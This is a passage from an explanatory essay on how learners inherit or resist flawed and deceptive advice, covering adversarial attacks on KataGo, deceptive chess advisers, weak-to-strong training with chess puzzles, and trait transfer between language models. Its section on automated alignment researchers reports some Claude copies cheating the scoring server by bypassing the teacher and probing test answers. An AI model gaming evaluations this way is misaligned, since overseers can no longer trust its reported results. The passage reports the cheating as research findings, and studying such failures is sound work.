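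For the second defence, the researchers trained KataGo against the latest adversary, trained a new adversary against the improved KataGo, and repeated this nine times. About 18% of KataGo's training games were against the adversary. The final version beat all the earlier adversaries, usually losing no more than a few percent of games. But at 512 search steps, it lost 81% of games to a new adversary that had used less than 5% as much computing power as the defence. The training still had some benefit, since that adversary won only 4% of games at 4,096 steps.

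The third defence tested whether the flaw came from KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board by combining information from small neighbouring areas. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for deciding whether a group is safe, and that the rule might fail on large rings. Tseng and colleagues replaced the network with a vision transformer, which can compare distant parts of the board directly. The transformer learned only from games against itself and reached about the level of top professionals. It had the same flaw, and lost 2.5% of its games even to the original adversary, which had never played against it before. This leaves self-play as a likely cause, although the problem could also lie in deep learning more generally.

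People find the different kinds of ring about equally easy to deal with, but KataGo seems to learn a separate correction for each kind instead of a general rule. Correct labels therefore fixed the cases they covered but left much of the error in place. Tseng and colleagues are more hopeful about training on a much larger and more varied collection of attacks, because defending against any one attack takes little computing power. In their nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much as learning to resist them. They also suggest training against a varied population of opponents, which might discover such attacks without a separate search.

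As of late 2026, no published test seems to show a strong Go program withstanding newly trained adversaries. KataGo's latest major release supports transformer networks, which play better for the same amount of compute. But the flaw remained after an earlier change to a transformer, so a new architecture alone is little reason to think it is gone.

### Would a student inherit the flaw?

No published experiment appears to test whether a student learns the cyclic error from its teacher. The closest is a 2024 study by Wu and colleagues, which Tseng and colleagues describe. The study's network combined convolutional and transformer layers and learned from recorded games instead of self-play. It was more reliable than a similar convolutional network on a set of cyclic positions, but still got some wrong. Tseng and colleagues say the games in this study and a similar one came from other programs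 and from humans, so it is hard to tell how much of the error came from imitating a flawed program.

A student that has the flaw may not have inherited it, since the vision transformer developed it without a teacher. A better test would be to train two identical students on the same positions, one with labels from the original KataGo and the other with labels from a later version that had trained on cyclic positions. Both would then face the kinds of ring that the later version handles correctly. If only the first student failed, the error would have come from its teacher's labels. Repeating the test with every ring removed from the training positions would show whether the students had copied particular wrong labels or had learned a faulty rule from ordinary play.

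## Chess players with advisers who may deceive them

KataGo misjudges rings by accident. An adviser that is trying to make its client lose can do more damage with less bad advice, because it can save that advice for positions where it matters most and the client is least likely to notice. But unlike a program training on fixed labels, the client can ask an adviser for reasons, compare advisers, and see how earlier advice turned out before taking more.

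### Advisers trained to help or to harm

In *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety*, Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2020) proposed training some chess advisers to be honest and others to deceive. They wanted to study how people should handle advice from an oracle far more intelligent than they are. An oracle is an AI system that can affect the world only by sending messages. Chess suits this question because chess programs already play far better than people.

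The design has four programs: a player, an opponent of about the same strength, a friendly oracle and an anti-aligned oracle. Both oracles have more computing power than the player. One of them, chosen at random, advises the player for the whole game. The player receives the probability of getting each oracle, but not which one was chosen. Before each move, the oracle sends a message, which might be a single move, several moves or a move with reasons. Training rewards the friendly oracle when the player wins and the anti-aligned oracle when the player loses. The programs improve by playing many games, as AlphaZero did. The opponent trains separately so that it does not adapt to the player having an adviser.

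The experimenters would then measure how likely the oracle has to be friendly before the player starts listening to it. A cutoff of 40% would be a worse result than one of 20%. To check that the player uses the advice, they could make it choose a move before hearing from the oracle, then let it keep that move or switch to one the oracle proposed.

A player should sometimes follow advice that is probably hostile. Suppose a prize is behind one of N doors, the player can open only one, and the oracle knows where the prize is. If the oracle is friendly with probability p, and a hostile oracle always names an empty door, the named door has the prize with probability p. The other N − 1 doors share the remaining probability equally. The named door is the better choice when

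p > (1 − p) / (N − 1), which simplifies to p > 1/N

With ten doors, the player should follow even an oracle that has an 85% chance of being hostile. A chess player in a nearly lost position should also follow an adviser who is probably hostile, since bad advice can hardly make the position worse. Researchers can learn little from such cases about how to judge advice, so Miller and colleagues would try to avoid them.

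An oracle can also earn trust. In another of their games, the player opens two doors in turn, and the oracle recommends a door each time. One door hides a great prize, another a small prize, and the rest nothing. A friendly oracle recommends the door with the great prize first. A hostile oracle has no reason to copy this, because it would lose more by giving away the great prize than it could gain by misleading the player about the small one. Finding the great prize therefore proves that the oracle is friendly. This changes if one door hides a trap that goes off only when that door is opened second, and that does far more harm than the great prize does good. A hostile oracle then benefits from giving away the great prize, because the player will trust its next recommendation.

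Chess is closer to the game with the trap. A deceptive adviser can recommend good moves for most of a game and then make the player lose with one bad move. But the good moves may put the player so far ahead that it can win without more help. A friendly adviser may do better to recommend a slightly weaker move that the player can understand, since the strongest move may look strange to the player.

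### Training a weak player on corrupted advice

The experiment Jérémy Scheurer sketched turns advice back into labels. He sketched it in reply to a proposal for "artificial sandwiching". In ordinary sandwiching, which the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed, people who know less than a model try to get reliable work from it, and experts who know more than the model check the results. The artificial version replaces the non-experts with a weak model, so an experiment takes hours instead of weeks.

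Scheurer's design has an expert E, a weak learner H and an assistant A. E learns from a large collection of human games. H has the same number of parameters but learns from fewer games or for less time, so it has the capacity to become as good as E. A is the corrupted copy of E and gives a bad move with probability ε. H plays against itself, consulting A every turn or every few turns, then trains on those games and repeats the process. Without A, H would only imitate its own play, so any improvement would have to come from A's advice.

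When A's bad moves are random, following the most common advice removes the errors, so the experiment mostly tests how much data H needs.

H's own judgement matters more when the bad moves lose subtly. Suppose ε is 0.2, and H accepts all of A's good moves but rejects nine out of ten random ones because they look bad. Then about 2% of the advice H follows is wrong. If the bad moves look as good to H as the good ones, H follows all of A's advice, and 20% of it is wrong.

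Even so, Scheurer's worry that this is only learning from a noisy signal may also apply to subtle bad moves. Each time H asks, a fresh random draw decides whether A misleads H. If H asks about the same kind of position often enough, and ε is below one half, the good move is the most common answer, however subtle the bad ones are. A harder test would have A mislead H in every position of a certain kind, such as every blocked position, and be honest everywhere else. H could then consult A forever without learning what E would have played in those positions. Scheurer's first version of the idea allowed for fixed biases like this.

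The researcher who proposed artificial sandwiching was unsure whether the noisy version posed a hard problem specific to alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Nobody appears to have published results from Scheurer's experiment or the one with oracles.

### Two games of Deception Chess

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, suggested giving a chess player three expert advisers, two of them liars, to see whether the player improves. He wanted to explore whether people could use AI systems for alignment research without knowing if the systems were honest. Zane, a member of the forum LessWrong, organised two such games with human advisers, beginning in late 2023. Ideally, the opponent would always beat the player and always lose to the advisers, so that the player could win only by using the advice.

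| | First game | Second game |
|---|---|---|
| Player | Alex, rated about 800–900 | Max, new to chess |
| Opponent | Komodo 12, about 1200–1300 | Komodo 10, officially 1400 but probably weaker |
| Advisers | One honest and two deceptive, about 1500–1600 | One honest and two deceptive, about 1900 |
| Time used, out of three hours | 2.5 hours | Just over 2 hours |
| Result | Win | Loss |

(Komodo is a chess program, here in versions on the website Chess.com. The ratings for the first game are rough estimates on the US Chess Federation's scale, and those for the second are on Chess.com's, which tends to run higher.)

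In the first game, described in *Deception Chess* (Zane, 2023), Zane was the honest adviser, and Aphyer and Adam Yedidia were the deceivers. If the estimated ratings are right, Alex alone would have scored about 9% against the opponent.

Aphyer planned to win Alex's trust by being almost entirely honest, then betray it late in the game. Adam was more aggressive, and on move 17 suggested a pawn advance that turned out to be White's first big mistake. Alex noted that Adam had recommended it. Adam also kept suggesting a king move that everyone else thought was terrible. Backing down was hard, because an honest adviser would know that the other two were lying and would not be persuaded by them.

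On move 21, Zane, the honest adviser, recommended an active queen move to the centre of the board. Aphyer, a deceiver, privately agreed that it was the best move, but warned Alex that the queen might get trapped and that the suggestion was probably a plot. Alex believed Aphyer and chose a quieter move. Engine analysis later showed that Black could have trapped the queen, so Aphyer had accidentally saved Alex from Zane's mistake. Near the end, Zane recommended a pawn move to reach a simpler endgame that Zane thought was winning. Alex refused because the move looked like a suspicious sacrifice.

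Komodo then played so badly that Aphyer never got the chance to carry out the betrayal. Alex won, but thought there was a 70% chance that Aphyer was the honest adviser.

Alex concentrated on comparing the moves instead of testing the advisers. He avoided risky positions and took agreement among all three advisers as a strong sign that a move was good. Relying on agreement protects well against lies, because one of the three has to be honest, but not against a mistake they share. On move 21, all three seem to have thought the same wrong move was good, and they disagreed only because Aphyer was trying to deceive Alex.

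In the second game, the honest adviser was Conor Bekaert, and the deceivers were Blake Young and Henri Lemoine. Max followed Conor's advice several times, but on move 17 he rejected Conor's strong recommendation to trade queens and played a knight move that the deceivers preferred. On move 22, Blake suggested taking a rook in the corner with the knight. Conor insisted that this was a horrible blunder, but Max was worried about the time and took the rook at once. White replied by taking Max's queen, and gave checkmate on move 34.

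Max lost the game but afterwards was sure, correctly, that Blake had lied. On learning that there was a second liar, Max correctly named Henri, with 90% confidence. Alex won despite having trusted a deceiver.

Zane was worried that the liars had done better against the weaker player. Max could not follow lines of more than a move or two, so the advisers had to argue from general principles, and Conor found it hard to make the honest advice sound more convincing than the liars' advice. This plausibly explains the difference, but two games with different people are very little evidence. Zane reports no games in which Alex or Max faced the same opponent without advisers, and he never organised a third game.

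### Were the clock and the notation part of the test?

Max was also unfamiliar with chess notation. At one point the advisers suggested the pawn move h6, and Max played g6 instead. Zane called this confusion and the short time limit "confounders", meaning they made it harder to tell how much the deception had mattered.

One reader objected that confusion and haste are part of what the game is supposed to imitate. People who take advice from far more knowledgeable AI systems will also make basic errors in their code or algebra, and good advisers should anticipate them. Honest advisers could have asked Max to spend a few minutes reviewing the notation. If fear of the liars had made this impossible, that would have been worth knowing too.

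Another reader replied that a beginner who keeps mixing up the notation would lose even with three honest advisers. Nobody would give a difficult programming task to someone who had never written code, however good the advice. Zane agreed that the confusion was unintended and conceded that the time limit was deliberate, but still thought a longer game would better model the real problem.

Both sides have a point, because the objector wants to know whether a confused person can get good results from mixed advice, while Zane wants to know how much harm the lies do. A game with the same beginner, opponent and clock but three honest advisers would help to separate these questions. If Max lost that game as well, the lies were probably not the main problem.

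More time would also allow a stronger check. Before the first game, a volunteer pointed out that a player with enough time could tell two advisers who disagreed to play the position out against each other. Zane did not want to allow this, because nobody can test a plan for a powerful AI system in a separate world before trying it in ours.

### Questioning advisers about a single move

Willis (2023), in *AI debate*, tried a quicker version with a single position and a choice of moves. Willis wrote the arguments for two advisers, one honest and one deceptive, and invited forum readers to decide which to trust.

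In one position, people could only read a finished debate. Three players, with self-reported ratings of about 1450, 1900 and 2100 on various scales, all preferred the deceptive adviser's move. The weakest player at first trusted the honest adviser, but became suspicious because its main line was too long to check. The strongest dismissed one of the honest adviser's arguments as nonsense, although Willis really believed it. The test was difficult because the two moves were close in strength.

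In the other position, readers could question the advisers. The 1450-rated player questioned them at length and ended up 75% confident in the deceptive one. An engine evaluated White as about two pawns ahead after the honest adviser's move and about two pawns behind after the deceptive adviser's move.

The deceiver had claimed that White would win material if Black replied with a certain pawn capture. The player checked other lines with the honest adviser but never asked about that one. Willis thought asking would have revealed the disagreement, since each adviser answered only the questions it was asked and did not respond to the other's claims. Even then, the player would have had to decide which adviser to believe. The player concluded that catching the mistake would have taken at least two more questions.

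### How few moves it takes

A deceptive adviser can be honest most of the time and still succeed, because a few moves decide many chess games. As part of a study of cheating, *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (Keren, 2026) measured the effect of a few good moves. Two copies of Stockfish played each other at a reduced strength of 1500, and a helper occasionally chose a move for White. The helper was Stockfish at its full strength of 3190. Each average in the study comes from a million games.

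| Helper's moves per game (at most) | How the helper chose when to step in | White's average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.515 |
| 1 | At random | 0.512 |
| 5 | At random | 0.585 |
| 1 | When the immediate gain passed a threshold | 0.656 |
| 1 | By comparing the gain now with likely gains later | 0.705 |
| 2 | By comparing the gain now with likely gains later | 0.822 |
| 4 | When the immediate gain passed a threshold | 0.907 |

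Under the threshold rule, the helper stepped in if its move would raise White's expected score by at least a set amount, about 0.2 for a single move. The better rule also estimated whether a more valuable opportunity was likely to come later. It measured a move's value by its effect on the final result, assuming the two weak players would play the rest of the game themselves.

One well-chosen move was worth about 140 rating points by the Elo formula, and two were worth about 255. The benefit would be smaller for people, who are worse than the weakened Stockfish at turning an advantage into a win. Keren estimates that a human player with one such move would score about 0.63.

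Help on five randomly chosen moves improved results less than help on one well-chosen move, so most of the benefit came from the timing. The helper chose the moment by comparing its own move with the one White was about to play. A player who must decide when to ask for advice can't make that comparison, and may feel most confident just before a blunder. Keren did not test a hostile helper, but one or two bad moves at the right moments could presumably do a similar amount of harm if the player accepted them.

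### Choosing between two advisers

Comparing advisers can help even when neither is deceptive. Shoresh and Loewenstein (2025), in *Modeling the Centaur*, paired a Maia network that imitates players rated 1900 with a Leela network of similar strength that had learned only from self-play. Neither used search. When they disagreed, a selector chose between their moves. This combined system played 1,000 games against a weakened version of Stockfish.

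| Player or selector | Average score |
|---|---|
| Leela alone | 0.352 |
| Maia alone | 0.400 |
| Stockfish as selector, search depth 1 | 0.478 |
| Stockfish as selector, best result at any depth tested | 0.501 |
| Selector trained on game results | 0.544 |
| Simulation that knew how the opponent would reply | 0.799 |

To train their selector, the researchers took positions where Maia and Leela disagreed, played the game out after each of the two moves, and recorded the results. The selector learned from these results which adviser to follow in a given position. The researchers gave it the board but not the advisers' moves or the rules of chess. It still learned some chess, since it attended more to pieces under attack.

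The trained selector did better than Stockfish, although Stockfish at its deepest search would have scored 0.942 playing its own moves. Shoresh and Loewenstein suggest that Stockfish did worse as a selector because it evaluated each move as if it would play the rest of the game itself, when Maia and Leela had to play on from the resulting position. The trained selector had learned from games that Maia and Leela finished.

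Both selectors did much worse than the simulation, which tried out each of the two moves against the actual opponent before choosing. No player can do that in a real game. The simulation scored about 310 Elo points above Maia, compared with 100 for the trained selector.

The gains shrank when the researchers used stronger Leela networks and stronger opponents. In the two most unequal teams, neither selector did better than Leela alone. The simulation still did better than Leela alone, so Maia must sometimes have had the better move, but the selectors could not tell when. A much weaker adviser can therefore have useful knowledge that is very hard to identify. These advisers behaved the same way throughout, whereas a deceiver could change its behaviour once it knew what the selector had learned to trust.

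### Deferring when you do not know

A learner that cannot judge advice can still answer the questions it knows and copy the adviser on the rest. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, suspect that this strategy explains part of an encouraging 2022 result from Bowman and colleagues, in which people who could talk to a language model answered more questions correctly than either the people or the model alone. On factual questions, participants who exchanged more than one round of messages with the model were less likely to be right, which is evidence against Bowman and colleagues' view that cross-examining it had helped. Recchia and colleagues inferred the strategy from this pattern and did not observe people using it.

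Suppose someone knows the answers to 30% of a set of two-choice questions and guesses the rest, while the model is right 75% of the time on both kinds. Then:

person alone = 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.50 = 0.65

person who defers when unsure = 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.825

The pair beats both the person and the model, but the person catches none of the model's errors on the questions they don't know, so any bias the model has on those questions remains in the pair's answers. If the model improves until it knows everything the person knows, the pair does no better than the model alone. In the version published in 2026, Recchia and colleagues conclude that the rule provides no meaningful oversight as models become more capable.

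They also ran two experiments with questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language, so that few participants would know the answers. The language models were 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In both experiments the model answered 75% of the questions correctly, and participants knew that it was usually but not always right.

In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four questions before and after talking to the model. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have reached 75% by always accepting the model's original answer. They were right on 72 of the 192 questions that the model had got wrong, and their overall accuracy implies that they were wrong on about 100 of the 576 that it had got right.

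In 40 of the 72 successes, participants used questions to get the model to contradict itself, worked out the answer by combining its replies, or both. In another 20, the model gave the right answer during the conversation. Participants who first read the model's arguments for both possible answers did better when its original answer was wrong, though their overall accuracy was not significantly higher. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would probably fail against a skilled deceiver or a model whose false beliefs were consistent.

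In the second experiment, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions. They read GPT-4's answer and its reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half of them also received a list of points to check, written by GPT-4. Those with the list were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. In both groups, researching the questions made people more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones.

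## Chess puzzles labelled by a weaker model

Most of the learners so far started out weaker than their experts. In 2023 experiments at OpenAI, Burns and colleagues trained strong models with weaker ones as teachers, and one of their three tests used chess puzzles.

### The puzzle experiment

The models all belonged to the GPT-4 family and had the same basic design. Pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text, took about ten million times as much computing power for the largest model as for the smallest. The pretraining text included chess games between players rated 1800 or higher, so the models had been trained on plenty of competent chess before the experiment began.

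The puzzles came from Lichess. A model received the moves of a game up to the puzzle position and had to give the best next move. Only the first move of the solution counted. The experiment had four steps:

1. A small model trained on 50,000 puzzles with correct answers and became the teacher.
2. The teacher gave its most likely move in another 50,000 puzzles. These moves, right or wrong, were the labels.
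3. A larger model, the student, trained on the labels.
4. For comparison, the same large model trained on correct answers instead. Its accuracy is the student's ceiling.

The researchers tested the models on 5,000 new puzzles. The teacher always gave its most likely move, so it would have repeated its mistakes if asked again, and a vote over its answers could not have removed them.

### How much of the gap the student closes

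Burns and colleagues measure success by the performance gap recovered:

performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

Suppose the teacher solves 30% of the puzzles, the student solves 42%, and the ceiling, which is the student's score when trained on correct answers, is 70%. The student has recovered (42 − 30) / (70 − 30) = 0.30 of the gap between the teacher and the ceiling. A value of 0 means the student only matches its teacher, and a value of 1 means it reaches the ceiling.

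On chess puzzles, students with the smallest teachers recovered almost none of the gap between their teacher's accuracy and the accuracy they could reach with correct labels. Students closer in size to their teacher could recover more than 40% of it. With the same teacher, larger students recovered a smaller share, because their accuracy hardly rose with size while the accuracy they could reach with correct labels increased.

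By contrast, larger students recovered more of the gap than smaller ones on 22 language tasks, such as judging whether an answer to a science question was correct. GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap with a teacher at the level of GPT-2, a much older and smaller model. In the third test, predicting which of two chatbot replies people preferred, students usually recovered only about a tenth.

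A strong student can get worse in training and still outscore its teacher, so a positive score doesn't show that the labels helped. In some of the chess tests, students with much weaker teachers did worse than the same models with no puzzle training.

The researchers recovered more of the gap, especially for the largest students, when they used two intermediate models instead of training the final student directly. The teacher trained a slightly larger model, which then labelled 50,000 new puzzles for a larger one, and so on up to the final student. This method helped only slightly on the language tasks and not at all on predicting preferences.

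### Which mistakes the student copies

A student that solved every puzzle would agree with its teacher only on the puzzles the teacher got right. The students often agreed with their teachers noticeably more than that, so they must have shared some wrong answers. Suppose the teacher is right on 40% of the puzzles and the student agrees with it on 60%. They can share a right answer on at most 40%, so they share a wrong one on at least 20%, which is a third of the teacher's mistakes. The student may not have copied all of these, since both models learned from the same games and could have picked up the same misconceptions.

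Larger students agreed with their teachers less. On the language tasks, they also repeated fewer of their teachers' mistakes. This is surprising, because a larger model has more capacity to learn those mistakes. Burns and colleagues suggest that it may be hard for a pretrained model to reproduce another model's errors from a limited number of examples.

More examples would probably make the copying worse, and the language tasks showed signs of this. When the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose and then fell before it had seen all the labels once. Stopping training at the best moment would have recovered about 15 percentage points more of the gap, but finding that moment requires correct answers.

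### Drawing out knowledge and supplying it

Burns and colleagues explain the gains by saying that the labels elicit knowledge instead of teaching it. Before the experiment, a large model trained on many chess games can predict a human player's next move, including blunders, and has also learned a lot about which moves are good. Training on the puzzle labels determines which of these abilities it uses. It could match many of the labels by playing the best move it can find, which requires little new learning. To match all of them, it would have to learn exactly how a much smaller model goes wrong, which takes more examples.

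An experiment with easy puzzles supports this explanation. Models trained on correct answers to puzzles rated 800 or below did well on the full test, and better than models with no puzzle training. But on puzzles rated 2000 or above, they did no better than the models with no puzzle training, or slightly worse. Training on easy puzzles seems to have prompted the models to use skills they already had, without teaching them the skills that hard puzzles require.

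The researchers also tested how easily they could read the correct answers to language tasks from a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing a question. They used correct answers to fit a simple linear rule to the activations. The rule was right 72% of the time on the original model and 78% after the model had trained on a weak teacher's labels. Training the whole model on correct answers reached 82%. Training on the flawed labels had therefore made the correct answers easier to read from the activations.

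If the student often knows better than its teacher, it should help to give the student's own opinion some weight. Burns and colleagues did this by changing the training target to

target = (1 − α) × teacher's label + α × student's own answer

where α rose to as much as 0.75 during training. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the median gap recovered on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. The method was designed for questions with two possible answers, so the researchers did not use it for chess.

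None of this would help a learner that lacks the relevant knowledge. ChessFormer started with no knowledge of chess, so the labels had no existing skill to elicit, and giving weight to its own predictions would only have reinforced its early guesses. The same is true of a beginner learning from the master who overvalues bishops.

Even for strong students, the results may be too encouraging. The models' pretraining data included human discussions of many of the test subjects, which probably made their knowledge easier to elicit. Burns and colleagues also point out that future models will be very good at predicting what people would say, so they may copy a human teacher's mistakes more easily than GPT-4 copied a small model's.

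### When disagreement measures the gain

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that, under certain conditions, a strong student improves on its teacher by at least as much as it disagrees with it:

student's error ≤ teacher's error − disagreement

All three quantities are average squared differences. The disagreement, which they call the misfit, is how far the student's predictions remain from the teacher's labels after training. The theorem has four conditions:

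- The task is to predict a number, and squared error is the measure of success.
- If the student can learn two rules, it can also learn any weighted average of them. This holds when training adjusts only the last linear layer of a network.
- The correct rule is one that the student can learn.
- The student finds the rule that fits the teacher's labels best, as it would with unlimited data.

In a chess example, a position and its mirror image with the colours exchanged both have a true expected score of 0.6 for the player to move. The teacher doesn't account for this symmetry and labels them 0.9 and 0.5. The student's design forces it to give both positions the same score, so the closest it can get to the labels is their average, 0.7.

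| | Position | Mirror image | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.6 | 0.6 | – |
| Teacher | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Student | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.01 |

The average squared difference between student and teacher is 0.04, which exactly equals the student's gain. The student's remaining error comes from the teacher overrating the two positions by 0.1 on average. The student learns this error because it can express it.

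Now suppose the two positions are not equivalent, their true scores are 0.9 and 0.5, and the teacher scores both correctly. A student that can only give them the same score will again choose 0.7. It still disagrees with the teacher by 0.04, but now all of that disagreement is the student's error. The third condition fails because the student cannot learn the correct rule.

Charikar and colleagues found the same reversal in simulations. When a network with better internal representations learned from a worse one, its gain over the teacher almost exactly equalled its disagreement with the teacher. When they swapped the two networks, the disagreement measured how much accuracy the student lost. The larger network was not always the stronger one. With very little pretraining data, it learned worse representations than the smaller network, and its disagreement with its teacher corresponded to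 a loss in accuracy.

The theorem covers predicting a number, not choosing among possible moves. The OpenAI chess results also suggest that disagreement with the teacher is a less reliable sign of improvement on chess puzzles. Larger students agreed less with their teachers, but with the smallest teachers they were hardly more accurate, so the moves they chose instead cannot have been much better on average.

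By this theorem, a student that reproduces its teacher perfectly gains nothing, but a student that is merely able to do so may still learn something better from a limited number of labels. Wu and Sahai (2025), in *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, proved this for a simplified model in which the teacher's labels are barely better than guesses. The student could represent the teacher's rule exactly, and it fitted all its training labels. With too few labels, it did no better than guessing. With enough labels, its accuracy on new cases approached 100%, because the features it used to describe each case emphasized the true pattern more than the teacher's features did.

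A strong student can also disagree with its teacher and be wrong. *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) examines cases where the student is confidently wrong in the teacher's blind spots. Across four training methods and two sets of human preference data, the variance of the student's confidence scores was a better warning sign of these failures than how closely its scores tracked the teacher's.

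### Training a filter to recognise wrong labels

Another approach is to remove the teacher's wrong labels before the student trains on them. Burns and colleagues tried keeping only the labels in which the teacher was most confident. On both chess and language tasks, this helped only when the labels were very inaccurate.

In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small neural network to filter the teacher's labels. They gave the teacher Lichess puzzles with known solutions and recorded its activations as it finished writing each move. The filter learned to predict from these activations whether the move was correct. The researchers then had the teacher label new puzzles, kept the 50,000 labels that the filter scored highest, and trained the student on them.

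Given a right move and a wrong move by the smaller of the two teachers, the filter scored the right one higher about 91% of the time. In a separate test, a filter that used the teacher's activations from just before the teacher wrote its move was much less accurate than one that used activations from afterwards. The filter's score therefore seems to depend on the move as well as on the difficulty of the puzzle.

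The researchers used two families of open language models, Qwen3 and OLMo2, with the smallest model in each family as the teacher. They first trained each teacher briefly on 10,000 solved puzzles, because the original models often failed to write a valid move. The Qwen3 teacher (0.6 billion parameters) solved 6.9% of the test puzzles, and the OLMo2 teacher (1 billion parameters) solved 28.5%.

| Student (parameters) | Random sample of teacher's labels | Filtered labels | Correct labels | Gap recovered with filter |
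|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 10.6% | 15.5% | 14.9% | 1.08 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 22.1% | 25.4% | 23.0% | 1.15 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 27.0% | 35.4% | 36.3% | 0.97 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 33.7% | 38.0% | 37.0% | 1.03 |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 38.1% | 44.1% | 39.9% | 1.13 |
| OLMo2, 1 billion | 34.7% | 37.4% | 37.7% | 0.97 |
| OLMo2, 7 billion | 37.0% | 41.2% | 52.9% | 0.52 |
| OLMo2, 13 billion | 38.3% | 41.5% | 54.5% | 0.50 |

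(The last column uses OpenAI's formula. Uzunoğlu and colleagues report higher figures for the OLMo2 students because they measure recovery from an untrained student's score of zero instead of from the teacher's score.)

Four of the eight students did significantly better with filtered labels than with correct ones, and a fifth, the smallest OLMo2 model, did about equally well with either. The other three did worse with filtered labels, one by less than a point and the two larger OLMo2 models by 12 to 13 points.

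The results without a filter are good evidence that labels can elicit knowledge a student already has. The largest Qwen3 student solved 38.1% of the puzzles after training on a random sample of labels, only about 7% of which were right. It could hardly have learned that much chess from such a weak teacher. It probably learned from the labels how to write its answers and relied mostly on its own knowledge of chess to solve the puzzles.

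The students in the two columns trained on different puzzles. When the largest student trained on the filtered puzzles with the official solutions instead of the weak teacher's moves, it scored 43.6%, almost the same as with the teacher's moves. Most of the advantage of training on the teacher's moves over the 39.9% in the table therefore came from the choice of puzzles.

The filter tended to keep easier puzzles, but this explains only part of the gain. Training on randomly chosen labels with the same mix of difficulty helped the students with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters, but not the two larger ones. About 5% of the filtered labels differed from the official solution, but about two thirds of those moves still led to checkmate, so some puzzles had more than one good move.

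The poor results for the larger OLMo2 students are harder to explain. Wrong labels are not the main reason, since about 93% of the labels the filter selected from the OLMo2 teacher were correct. These students gained far more from correct labels than the Qwen3 students did, so they may have been better able to learn from hard puzzles. A filter that tends to select easy puzzles would leave those out.

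As in OpenAI's experiment, a chain of models worked better than a single large step. When each Qwen3 student taught the next, the 14-billion-parameter model reached 48.2%, compared with 44.1% when it learned directly from the smallest teacher. Without filtering, the chain reached only 39.1%.

The method still depends on trusted labels. A filter trained on 1,000 solved puzzles was useful, and one trained on 50,000 was much better, but someone with 50,000 solved puzzles could train the student on them directly. A filter is more valuable when it can be trained where correct answers are plentiful and used where they are scarce. Filters trained on one set of multiple-choice questions worked on other sets, but a filter trained on chess was little better than chance on general-knowledge questions.

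A filter can remove a biased label but cannot replace it with the right one. If the filter learned to reject the master's moves in blocked positions, the student would no longer learn to keep the bishop in those positions. A strong student might then work out the right move from its own knowledge, but a beginner would have no examples of such positions.

### Automated researchers try to close the gap

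Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an attempt to have AI systems find better ways for strong students to learn from weak teachers. Anthropic gave nine copies of its language model Claude Opus 4.6 the tools to run experiments, a forum for sharing results and a server that scored their methods by the performance gap recovered. Each copy started with a different, deliberately vague suggestion about what to try.

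The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred. The teacher was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student was a newer one with 4 billion. Two human researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap. The nine copies of Claude then worked for five more days, a total of 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000, and their best method recovered 0.97 of the gap.

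That figure is probably too high. Claude could submit unlimited attempts, so it could keep adjusting its methods to suit the test. Wen, Qiu and colleagues say in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the full account of the study, that this effectively turned the test data into tuning data. The method's results on tasks that Claude had not used to develop it are a better check. On those tasks, it recovered 0.94 of the gap in judging answers to mathematics problems and 0.47 in judging computer code, where the best human-tuned method recovered about half as much.

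Several of the methods that Claude found work by combining the teacher's labels with the student's own knowledge. One of them, which recovered 0.78 of the gap, estimates how likely each label is to be wrong and corrects it using the student's initial opinion. Suppose the teacher prefers reply B and is right 60% of the time in such cases, while the student initially gives reply A an 80% chance of being better. If the two opinions are independent, the probability that A is better is

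(0.8 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 0.73

so the corrected label favours A. If the student had no opinion and gave each reply 50%, the result would be 0.40, and the label would still favour B. A student with no knowledge of its own would therefore be left with its teacher's answer.

This dependence on the student's knowledge also seems to explain some of the failures. Another leading method recovered 0.75 of the gap on mathematics but made the student worse on code. Wen and colleagues attribute this to its heavy reliance on the student's initial predictions, which were much weaker on code. The label-correcting method gained only half a point, within the range of chance, when they tried it on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, with the company's own training system. The model's initial preferences were too weak to correct the labels, though they suspect a better way of asking for them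 would have helped.

Automated researchers have since transferred their methods to larger models more successfully, though on a different problem. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception. Their best methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than the ones used to develop them.

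In the weak-to-strong study, some copies of Claude raised their scores by cheating. One found that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher and had the student always choose that answer. Another ran the code to see whether it worked. Some worked out the correct answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking the score. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified such entries. The performance gap recovered depends only on the student's final accuracy, so a high score does not show that the student learned anything from its teacher.

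## Language models that pass hidden traits to their students

Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained a filter that removed a weak teacher's wrong moves one at a time. The same approach could remove the outputs that show a strong teacher's bias and leave the rest for training the student, but only if someone can recognise which outputs carry the bias. In 2025, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues found that students acquired a teacher's favourite animal from lists of numbers in which nobody could recognise the bias. They called this effect subliminal learning.

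### How a student came to prefer owls

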